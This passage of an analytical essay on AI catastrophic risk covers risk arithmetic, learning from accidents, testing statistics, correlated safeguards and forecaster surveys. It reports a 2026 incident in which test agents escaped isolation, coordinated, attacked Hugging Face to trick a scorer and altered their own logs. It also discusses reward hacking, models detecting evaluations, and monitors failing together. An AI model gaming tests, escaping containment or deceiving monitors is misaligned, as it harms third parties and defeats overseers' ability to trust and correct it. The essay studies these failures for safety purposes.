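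An argument that lists five ways AI could cause a catastrophe is prone to this error. If separate listing inflated the total for AI by the same ratio as for natural deaths, the 14.1% in the opening example would fall to 11.2%. Nobody knows whether the ratio would be the same, and it could be much worse for small probabilities, because people rarely go below 1% for anything that sounds possible. Somebody who gave 1% to each of 20 imaginative scenarios would get a total of 18% without learning anything about AI.

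People also often make the opposite mistake of underrating whatever a list leaves out. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start. When the researchers removed whole branches, people should have moved all the probability of the missing causes to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it. Experienced mechanics did the same. Steinhardt worries that people make this mistake with unidentified risks.

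So we can't tell from psychology alone whether an estimate of the total risk is too high or too low. The total tends to rise when a disaster is broken into alternative routes and fall when a route is broken into steps, so an author can influence the answer by choosing the format. The best safeguard is to make the estimate in more than one way and look for the reason if the answers differ. Aviation regulators avoided the problem by starting from a known total and dividing it.

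### When one risk dominates

The argument from the total works only if several risks are of similar size. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated existential risk over the next century. He put unaligned AI at 1 in 10, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, unforeseen human-caused risks at 1 in 30 and other human-caused risks at 1 in 50. He put nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at 1 in 1,000 each, and natural risks at about 1 in 10,000 combined. His estimate for the total was about 1 in 6.

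Combining his figures with the formula gives a total risk of 17.8%. The total is still 17.6% without nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage or any natural risk, so several of the most famous threats to humanity hardly affect it. The three large entries besides AI raise the total from 10% to nearly 18%. The entry for unforeseen risks is as large as the one for engineered pandemics. Ord regards his figures as rough, and anyone who thinks 1 in 10 is far too high for AI will get a much lower total.

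His table compares AI with other dangers, but the same arithmetic applies to the different ways AI could cause a catastrophe. If mis-optimization had a 10% chance of causing one and the other four risks had 0.1% each, the total would be 10.4%. A critic who refuted the arguments about mis-optimization would reduce the total to 0.4%, so the case for precaution would depend on those arguments, and the other four risks would be listed mainly for rhetorical effect.

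How much this matters depends on the definition of a catastrophe. All five of Steinhardt's risks could plausibly reach Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold, so several risks contribute to the total. If only extinction counts, most of the five drop out or depend on a wider war, leaving one or two to add. The length of the list should therefore do little to reassure or alarm someone who worries mainly about extinction.

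### Smaller harms that weaken a society

The formula counts events that would each be a catastrophe on their own. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that this leaves out another way a catastrophe could happen. On the conventional view, which she calls decisive, one overwhelming event causes an existential catastrophe. On her accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms that don't look existential, the kind usually discussed under AI ethics, build up gradually until they pass a critical threshold.

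Suppose AI-generated fraud and false news make people distrust banks and elections, while automation cuts tax revenue and leaves many people angry. A cyber-attack then takes down the electricity grid. A healthy state would repair it within a week or two, but this one can't pay its engineers or persuade people to stay calm, and public order collapses. None of these harms was a catastrophe alone, and some were nearly certain to happen.

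Suppose that AI may put ten kinds of strain on a society, each with a 30% chance, and that the society can cope with five at once but breaks down under six. If the strains are independent, the chance of a breakdown is 4.7%. If they instead share a cause, so that half the time each strain has a 50% chance and half the time only 10%, the average is still 30% but the chance of a breakdown rises to 18.9%. The shared cause makes a breakdown four times as likely because a breakdown requires many strains at once, whereas among Steinhardt's separate routes a shared cause made a disaster somewhat less likely. Real strains would also cause one another, which would raise the figure further.

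The hypothesis is harder to test than a decisive scenario. Nobody knows where the threshold lies or whether a modern society has one, and societies can recover between shocks, as Europe and Japan did within a generation of the Second World War. A breakdown in one country would be a global catastrophe only if many countries depended on the same systems and weakened together. But many of the component harms are already visible, while there is no record of a decisive catastrophe to study.

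If Kasirzadeh is right, Steinhardt is wrong to set the bar at global catastrophe, because the small harms he would leave to liability lead to one. A court can make a company compensate customers its chatbot defrauded, but it cannot charge the company for making a country slightly less able to survive its next crisis.

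## What accidents and tests can and cannot show

Any total of this kind is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. In mature industries, engineers get those probabilities from past accidents and tests. Premise 6 of the argument for extra precaution is that such evidence cannot show that the risk from highly capable AI is low.

### How aviation learned from its crashes

In January 1954 a Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up over the Mediterranean, killing all 35 people on board. The airline stopped flying Comets while engineers modified everything they thought might have caused the crash. Flights resumed in March, and sixteen days later another Comet broke up, killing 21. British investigators then put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it to simulate flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the cabin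 split at the corner of an opening. Repeated pressurisation had cracked the metal, and designers of later airliners knew to look for this.

Airlines and regulators have investigated crashes this way ever since. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, calculated with a colleague that passengers who boarded a commercial flight between 1968 and 1977 had a 1 in 350,000 chance of dying on it. Between 2018 and 2022 the chance was 1 in 13.7 million, about 39 times lower. Better engines, radar and training account for much of the improvement, but the industry learned from accident reports where many of these changes were needed.

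Society can learn from accidents only if enough of it survives to investigate them and they happen often enough. Suppose each accident lets investigators remove 5% of the remaining risk, so that cutting the risk to a tenth takes 45 accidents. An industry that starts with 30 accidents a year, each killing 100 people, gets there in about six years, after 4,500 deaths. If the accidents are instead global catastrophes that start at a rate of one every fifty years and kill ten million people each, the same improvement comes after more than 8,000 years and 450 million deaths.

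Lessons from past accidents also help only if future accidents resemble them. The Comet findings helped other manufacturers because repeated pressurization cracks the metal of any airliner in much the same way. When near misses closely resemble crashes, people can learn the same lessons from them with less harm. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots and air traffic controllers report their mistakes, including many that hurt nobody. AI developers could learn in the same way if small failures of AI systems resemble the large ones that people fear.

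### Why AI accidents may teach less

The four features that Steinhardt says may make AI hard to control also make it harder to learn from AI accidents. The first is agent-like behaviour. If engineers block the route that an agent took last time, it may find another, whereas strengthening a cracked part of an airframe doesn't set off a search for other ways to fail.

The second is speed. Steinhardt expected AI to learn from experience while running much faster than a human brain. The Comet investigators needed months, and the aircraft stayed the same while they worked. AI developers often replace a model within months, and findings about the old model may not apply to the new one. Most of the change now comes from new models rather than from released models learning by themselves, so it is less sudden than Steinhardt feared, but still much faster than in aviation.

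Third, bridges fail in a fairly small number of ways, but a general-purpose AI system can do so many things that two of its accidents may have little in common.

AI acquires knowledge more easily than values. A system with the wrong goals may do everything people ask as long as that also serves its own goals, so there may be no small accident to investigate before a large one. Steinhardt adds that people often misjudge their own values and act against them, so a system that learned values from human behaviour would learn from data with systematic errors.

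In 2015 programmers still wrote most AI systems' goals by hand. Developers now shape a model's behaviour largely through training that rewards it for doing well. But a model that cheats undetected gets the same reward as one that does the work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software but instead found a way to copy the original, and received a high reward.

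### The case for trial and error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that societies usually become safer by making mistakes and learning from them. He contrasted trial and error with "trial without error", in which nobody may try something new until they have shown that it will do no harm. But often the only way to find out what harm something does is to try it.

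Refusing a risk can also make people less safe. Wildavsky gave the example of jogging, which raises the chance of a heart attack during the run but improves health overall. He also asked whether extra safety devices make nuclear plants safer, since each device is one more part that can fail or confuse the operators. Contemporary Thinkers' *Aaron Wildavsky* summarises his argument that if slightly toxic chemicals with a long history of use are banned, manufacturers may replace them with chemicals about which much less is known. He also thought that wealth protects people, because it pays for better food, housing and medical care. According to *Risks in the Modern World*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation, this led him to conclude that any safety rule must at least save more people than it kills.

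Wildavsky preferred resilience, the ability to recover from harm and learn from it, to trying to predict and prevent each danger. His preference makes most sense for dangers that nobody foresees. A good hospital is useful in an epidemic, an earthquake or a war, but a safeguard against one predicted danger is wasted if a different one occurs. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 did not change his mind. He wrote in a letter that April that accidents show that risk is part of life (Wildavsky, 1979, *Trial Without Error*).

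Wildavsky did allow exceptions, accepting in *Searching for Safety* that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. A decade earlier, *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) described a situation in which the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, so people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. That is close to Steinhardt's global-catastrophe bar, so the two men seem to agree on the principle and could disagree only about whether AI is such a case.

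Wildavsky also raises a harder objection, that prevention works best when people know which danger is coming and how to stop it. A global catastrophe from AI would be large enough for his exception, but nobody knows what form it would take. His argument therefore counts against elaborate safeguards designed for one imagined disaster, but much less against precautions that would help in many, such as being able to detect that a system is misbehaving and switch it off.

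### AI as a normal technology

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, applies similar reasoning to AI. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. Electric power did little for American productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, because new methods have to be turned into products and organisations then have to change their habits to use them.

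Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will spread most slowly where mistakes are most serious. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or the mistreatment of children, and found that most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years because developers could expand their road trials only as fast as safety allowed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that any AI system will have to prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. If a robot broke traffic laws because someone had asked it to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, they argue, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They therefore think an AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing a goal too literally, because a system prone to that would fail much earlier, when the stakes were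 low.

They also think companies and regulators can learn from experience. American steamboat, mining and meatpacking firms competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the costs. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while Uber sold its unit and Cruise fell behind after losing its licence.

They advocate resilience, which they take to include preparing before any harm occurs. They recommend early-warning systems, compulsory reporting of accidents, protection for whistleblowers and stronger defences for essential services. They oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands, partly because one leak or technical breakthrough could make it widely available when everyone is unprepared.

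Narayanan and Kapoor say they could be wrong if competition is fiercer than in other industries, if a careless company is big enough to bring down civilisation when it fails, or if an AI agent escapes and copies itself. Their analysis leaves out military AI. In May 2026 they added, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They said that schools, hospitals and power grids would be at real risk, and that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. Slow adoption therefore doesn't protect against cyber-attacks, even though it is a reason to expect unemployment to rise gradually.

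A critical reply, *AI is not normal technology*, objects that AI's effects may well be gradual at first, but that this doesn't make AI like earlier technologies. The objection is correct, though it doesn't show that AI is different either. A more specific weakness in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is their view that risks arise "primarily from AI deployment rather than from development". The limits they describe slow the use of AI in hospitals or on roads, but not what a developer does with an unreleased model on its own computers, where the best-documented AI accident of 2026 began.

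### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models ran as agents on computers that were supposed to be isolated from the internet and, in most cases, from one another. In July they got out and attacked Hugging Face, though no human had told them to. An unreleased research model did most of the damage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into some of OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 passwords and other secrets.

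OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack. The agents had already found a way to produce the test's answers without solving its problems. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check they were trying to get past, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

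OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. The table draws on OpenAI's account, the Axios report above, and Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not realise how serious this was |
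| 27 June | A security alert, which staff traced to the message board | Staff decided that the test did not need to stop |
| 4 July | The agents' activity had knocked out an internal service | OpenAI closed the routes it knew of and resumed testing, and by 8 July the agents had found new ones |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
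| 19 July | Another security alert | OpenAI began stopping the tests and the next day traced the break-in to its own agents |

The investigations found causes that developers can act on. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. The agents behaved worst when a task might be impossible and they had a lot of computing time to work on it. OpenAI's training had also sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems they were not supposed to touch. Since then, OpenAI has isolated its tests more strictly, monitored them more closely and begun training agents to stop when a task is impossible. It also paused some training while it made changes.

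OpenAI had a monitor for the reasoning that its models write out as they work, but did not use it on these tests. The company concluded that the current version of the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved the monitor after learning what to look for, so it might do worse against behaviour nobody has seen before.

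AI accidents may also be harder to investigate than air crashes. METR and Redwood had an advantage over investigators of a mechanical failure, because they could read the agents' reasoning in plain language. But some agents had altered the records of their own actions to deceive the scorer, which an aircraft can't do to its flight recorder. Forlini also points out that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents, so outsiders can't judge whether the wording contributed to the agents' behavior.

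Other developers had similar accidents. Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had broken into real systems during tests. Because these disclosures came after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could not have used them to prevent it.

A supporter of trial and error can point out that the damage was limited, that investigators found out what had happened within weeks, and that OpenAI made expensive changes. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", but the agents had shown warning signs since May. OpenAI's fix in early July closed particular routes, and the agents soon found others, as we would expect from Steinhardt's first reason. OpenAI made its most serious changes only after another company was harmed.

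The Comet's history is similar. After the first crash, engineers guessed at the cause and flights resumed. Investigators discovered the metal fatigue only after the second crash. Aviation could learn from its mistakes because each one killed dozens of people, not millions. The July breach supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that developers can correct AI systems after a limited failure. But it gives little reason to think that they would correct a dangerous system before its first serious failure, as preventing a global catastrophe would require.

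It is also uncertain how closely a future catastrophe would resemble this breach. The agents escaped, cooperated and gained access they were not supposed to have, all of which could be part of a much larger disaster. But those that took part did so to pass a test, and others refused. The breach is strong evidence that containment can fail, but weaker evidence about whether an AI system would try to keep power over people.

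### How many clean tests it takes

Developers can also look for dangerous behaviour in tests, before there is any accident. The difficulty is that even a long run of successful tests supports only a modest claim. Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

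(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0, to one decimal place. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 trials without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is about three divided by the number of trials. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one trial fails.

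For example, a developer might give an AI agent 10,000 simulated tasks and see no dangerous action. The true rate of dangerous actions could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If customers then gave the agent 100 million tasks a day, it could take 30,000 dangerous actions a day. The test is useful because it rules out a higher rate, but it does not show that the agent is safe. Waiting for a clean record in real use is no better for the largest risks. It would take about 300,000 years without a global catastrophe to show from experience alone that the chance of one is below 1 in 100,000 a year.

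In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered an aircraft computer that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or one failure in 10 billion hours. Engineers testing a single computer would wait an average of more than a million years for one failure. With 10,000 computers running at the same time, they would still wait 114 years.

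Butler and Finelli also looked for ways to reduce the testing needed. One is to measure how the failure rate falls as programmers fix faults, then extrapolate. But this would still take far too much testing to support a claimed failure rate of one in 10 billion. Another is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that a majority can outvote a faulty one. The calculated reliability is very high if the versions fail independently, but no feasible amount of testing could show that they do.

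Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another method in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what a person should believe about a program's future after watching it run for some time without failing. Suppose that the person starts out treating every possible failure rate as equally likely. After *t* hours without a failure, the chance that the program will run for another *s* hours without one is

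*t* / (*t* + *s*).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failing, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of running for another million. Someone with good reasons to trust the program before testing it can be more confident, but their confidence comes mostly from those reasons. Littlewood and Strigini considered reasons such as careful development methods and the record of earlier programs, and found none strong enough to make up for the limits of testing.

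Airliners with computerised flight controls have flown for decades with very few accidents caused by their software, but testing could not have proved beforehand that there would be so few. Regulators approve such software largely by checking how its makers specify, write and review it. This is harder for AI, because nobody writes the rules that a trained model follows. Steinhardt complained in 2015 that nobody could follow how the models of the day, which already had hundreds of thousands of learned numbers, reached a prediction. Today's models are far larger.

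### Tests that differ from real use

The rule of three applies only if the trials are like the situations in which people will use the system. Physical tests can often differ from ordinary use and still be informative, since a bridge that can hold 200 tonnes can also hold 100. A program, however, may solve a hard problem and fail on an easy one. Steinhardt cites a system for picking out names in text that was 92% accurate on one set of documents and only 58% accurate on another that looked much the same.

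Narayanan and Kapoor describe a more serious case, in which the American health-records company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found.

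More testing of the same kind would not have helped. Suppose testers leave out a kind of case that makes up 1% of a system's real use, and the system fails in 1 of every 100 such cases. Its overall failure rate is then at least 1 in 10,000, even if it has passed a billion tests. An attacker makes this worse by looking for the cases that testers missed.

A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is in ordinary use. After the July breach, OpenAI built a test of how often its model would try to compromise the computers around it. When the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get, the rate could be over 100 times lower than in the original evaluation. This suggests that OpenAI's product was much safer than its experiment, but it also means that a failure rate measured in one setting can be wrong by a factor of 100 in another.

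A system may also behave differently when it detects a test. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and to reduce pollution only then. American regulators said some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but an AI model might learn to do it if its training rewards good behaviour under observation.

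Models can already recognise many tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use, and asked them to identify which came from tests. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1, the best model scored 0.83, compared with a human baseline of 0.92. A model that recognises a test may not cheat on it, and newer models may be better or worse at recognising tests. But if a dangerous model recognised 99% of its tests and always behaved well in those, 3 million clean trials would provide only as much evidence as 30,000 trials it did not recognise. Developers can respond by making tests more realistic, as regulators did by measuring car emissions on the road, or by studying a model's internal workings for signs that it treats tests differently.

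### Safeguards that fail together

If developers can't show that any single safeguard is reliable enough, they can use several. As with an aircraft's hydraulic systems, multiplying the failure rates gives the chance that all of them fail only if the failures are independent.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, but two or more failed on the same case far more often than they would have by chance. The students had made different mistakes, but those mistakes tended to cause failures on the same difficult cases.

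Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained a year earlier why this should happen. Some cases are harder than others, so let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular case. If two programs come from separate teams, the chance that both fail on that case is θ². Over all cases, the chance that both fail is the average of θ², which equals

(average of θ)² + variance of θ.

Multiplying the failure rates gives only the first term. The second is zero only if all cases are equally hard.

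A second filter can help much less when some attacks are harder to spot than others. Suppose that two filters each miss 1% of attacks. If every attack is equally hard to spot, 1 in 10,000 gets past both. If instead a tenth of attacks are hard, and each filter misses 10% of those but none of the others, 1 in 1,000 gets past both. If 1% of attacks get past any filter and the others get past none, the second filter catches nothing that the first missed.

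A single decision can also cause several safeguards to fail together. OpenAI protects its public products with safety instructions, automatic reviews of risky actions and filters for dangerous requests. It left all of these out of the July evaluation, and did not monitor the agents' reasoning either, because it treated an internal test as needing less protection than a product. The only remaining safeguard was the isolation of the test computers, and the agents got past it. Inside OpenAI's systems, they could also read credentials for its security monitoring tool. With such access, a capable attacker who had got past one safeguard could disable another.

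Engineers can avoid some of these problems by relying less on what they cannot test. The designers of the Sizewell B reactor backed up its computerised emergency shutdown system with one that uses no software, so that safety would not depend on proving the software nearly perfect. The closest equivalent for testing an AI agent is to run it on a computer with no physical connection to any other. OpenAI's test computers could reach a shared internal service for installing software, which was connected to the internet, and the agents got out through it.

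## How likely the catastrophes are, and how good the estimates are

Accidents and tests can't show how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe, so most published figures come from asking people for estimates. If those estimates are too low, the case for precaution becomes a form of Pascal's mugging, an argument that relies on a tiny chance of an enormous loss.

### What forecasters say

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants included experts on particular risks and superforecasters. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters had finished in the top 2% for accuracy in an earlier tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. Participants made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another.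 Rose Hadshar reports that the median forecast of the probability that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 was 12% among 30 AI experts and 2.13% among 88 superforecasters. For extinction caused by AI, defined as a population below 5,000, the medians were 3% and 0.38%.

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so they paid people partly for predicting what the other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. This encourages careful thought if such thought brings everyone closer to the truth, but it also rewards knowing what the other participants believe.

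AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed far more people but asked less of each. It ran its survey of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The 2023 round included 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. One question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority of researchers gave very high figures.

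In the same round, AI Impacts asked other researchers how likely the catastrophe was to happen because humans can't control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, twice the median for the catastrophe from any cause, although the narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But mentioning a cause seems to have made the catastrophe easier to imagine, as Tversky and Koehler's theory would predict.

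The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, held between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The survey used the same 10% threshold as the 2022 tournament, but under two scenarios for AI in 2030: a slow one, in which it is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

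| When and who | Event | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, AI experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 12% |
| 2022, superforecasters | The same | 2.13% |
| 2023, AI researchers | AI causes extinction or permanent loss of power, no date given | 5% |
| 2026, AI experts, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2% |
| 2026, AI experts, if progress is rapid | The same | 10% |

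Combining the last two rows into a single figure requires an estimate of how likely rapid progress is. The Forecasting Research Institute had trouble with this question. In an earlier survey, it asked panellists what share of the panel would later say that each scenario had come true, then reported the answers as if they were probabilities of the scenarios. It corrected the wording after readers of its *Introducing LEAP* objected.

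Forecasters think smaller disasters are much more likely. In 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70% and the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts gave a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying the experts' two figures gives about a 15% chance of such an event by 2031.

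That is hard to reconcile with another survey from June 2026. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which panellists see a summary of one another's answers and may revise their own. According to the University of Queensland (2026), the panel judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results within five years if nobody acts to reduce them. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be over 85%. Even with practical precautions, the panel put five kinds above 10%.

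Part of the explanation is that the Delphi panel defined catastrophe broadly. A million deaths would count, but so would a global collapse of democracy or $100 billion of losses, a hundredth of Bostrom and Ćirković's $10 trillion threshold. The panel also judged 24 categories separately, which tends to inflate a total. The headline figure is therefore weak evidence about how likely events that kill millions of people are.

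### Why the groups differ, and what happened when they debated

In 2022 the superforecasters expected slower progress in AI than the experts did, and they were wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

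This doesn't settle which group is right about catastrophe. Across all the tournament's subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than a rule that predicted no change. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy so far and their estimates of long-term risk.

Superforecasters have since changed their minds about the speed of progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, they predicted that by 2028 AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours, while the experts predicted this would happen two years later. The superforecasters' old belief in slow progress therefore can't explain any remaining gap between the two groups' estimates of catastrophic risk.

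Some of the gap in 2022 probably came from who took part. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement work on existential risk. The readers also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. People who already worry about a subject are more likely to spend months discussing it. An extreme case is the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, whose median answer beforehand was between 40% and 60%, roughly ten times the median among researchers in AI Impacts' survey.

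The form of the question can matter even more. When the institute asked members of the public to give the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When it showed others examples of rare events and then asked for odds, the median was about 1 in 15 million. One of the institute's staff thought the effect would be smaller for experts, because most had already formed a view, and for superforecasters, because they are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but the two medians differ by a factor of about 750,000, so even a much smaller effect could matter.

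*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the published paper on the tournament, reports that debate had not materially moved either group after four months, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. So in 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a smaller, more intensive exercise, described in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. It chose 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. For eight weeks they read, wrote and held video calls. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

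By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main cause of their disagreement. They also mostly agreed about technology, with both giving about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would surpass human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the worried group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

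The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The two groups gave similar chances, 30% and 40% respectively, that within the next thousand years AI would do severe harm, such as a large fall in population or well-being. They disagreed mainly about whether people would have time to react.

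The groups also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But the participants' forecasts implied that resolving one of the top questions would close only about 5% of the gap. The sceptics said that demonstrations of this kind would change their views more than theory would.

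This episode may count against the worried group, since a long chain of reasoning that fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records may be weak. But superforecasters earned those records mostly on questions about politics and economics that could be settled within two years, and they did badly at predicting the speed of AI progress. Outsiders still have two starting points and little evidence for choosing between them.

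### What the evidence shows for each risk

Evidence about particular risks is better than evidence about the total risk, but most of the evidence about particular risks concerns the early steps towards a catastrophe. The risks below include biological misuse, which Steinhardt's list left out.

**Cyber-attack** is the risk with the most measurements. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that models completed about half of the institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders.

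Criminals and spies have used AI against real organisations too. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases that Anthropic discovered in 2025. A criminal with limited skills used an AI agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms of up to $500,000. Later that year, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to do 80–90% of the practical work in a spying campaign.

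The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about twice the figure for 2022. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Even $70 billion is less than 1% of the $10 trillion marker for a global catastrophe. The NotPetya attack of 2017, often called the costliest cyberattack ever, caused about $10 billion of damage. To reach global scale, attackers would have to disable power or payments in many countries at once and prevent repairs for weeks, while defenders used AI against them, and nobody has measured how likely that is.

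**Biological misuse.** *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) gives unusually direct evidence about one step, the laboratory work. In this randomised trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience were set tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it.

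So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a substantial effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62. The trial used models from mid-2025, and later ones may help more. Around the same time, Anthropic and OpenAI each added safeguards against biological misuse because they could not rule out that their newest models would give meaningful help. The trial doesn't show that they were wrong to add them, since a precaution against an uncertain danger can be sensible even if the danger turns out to be small.

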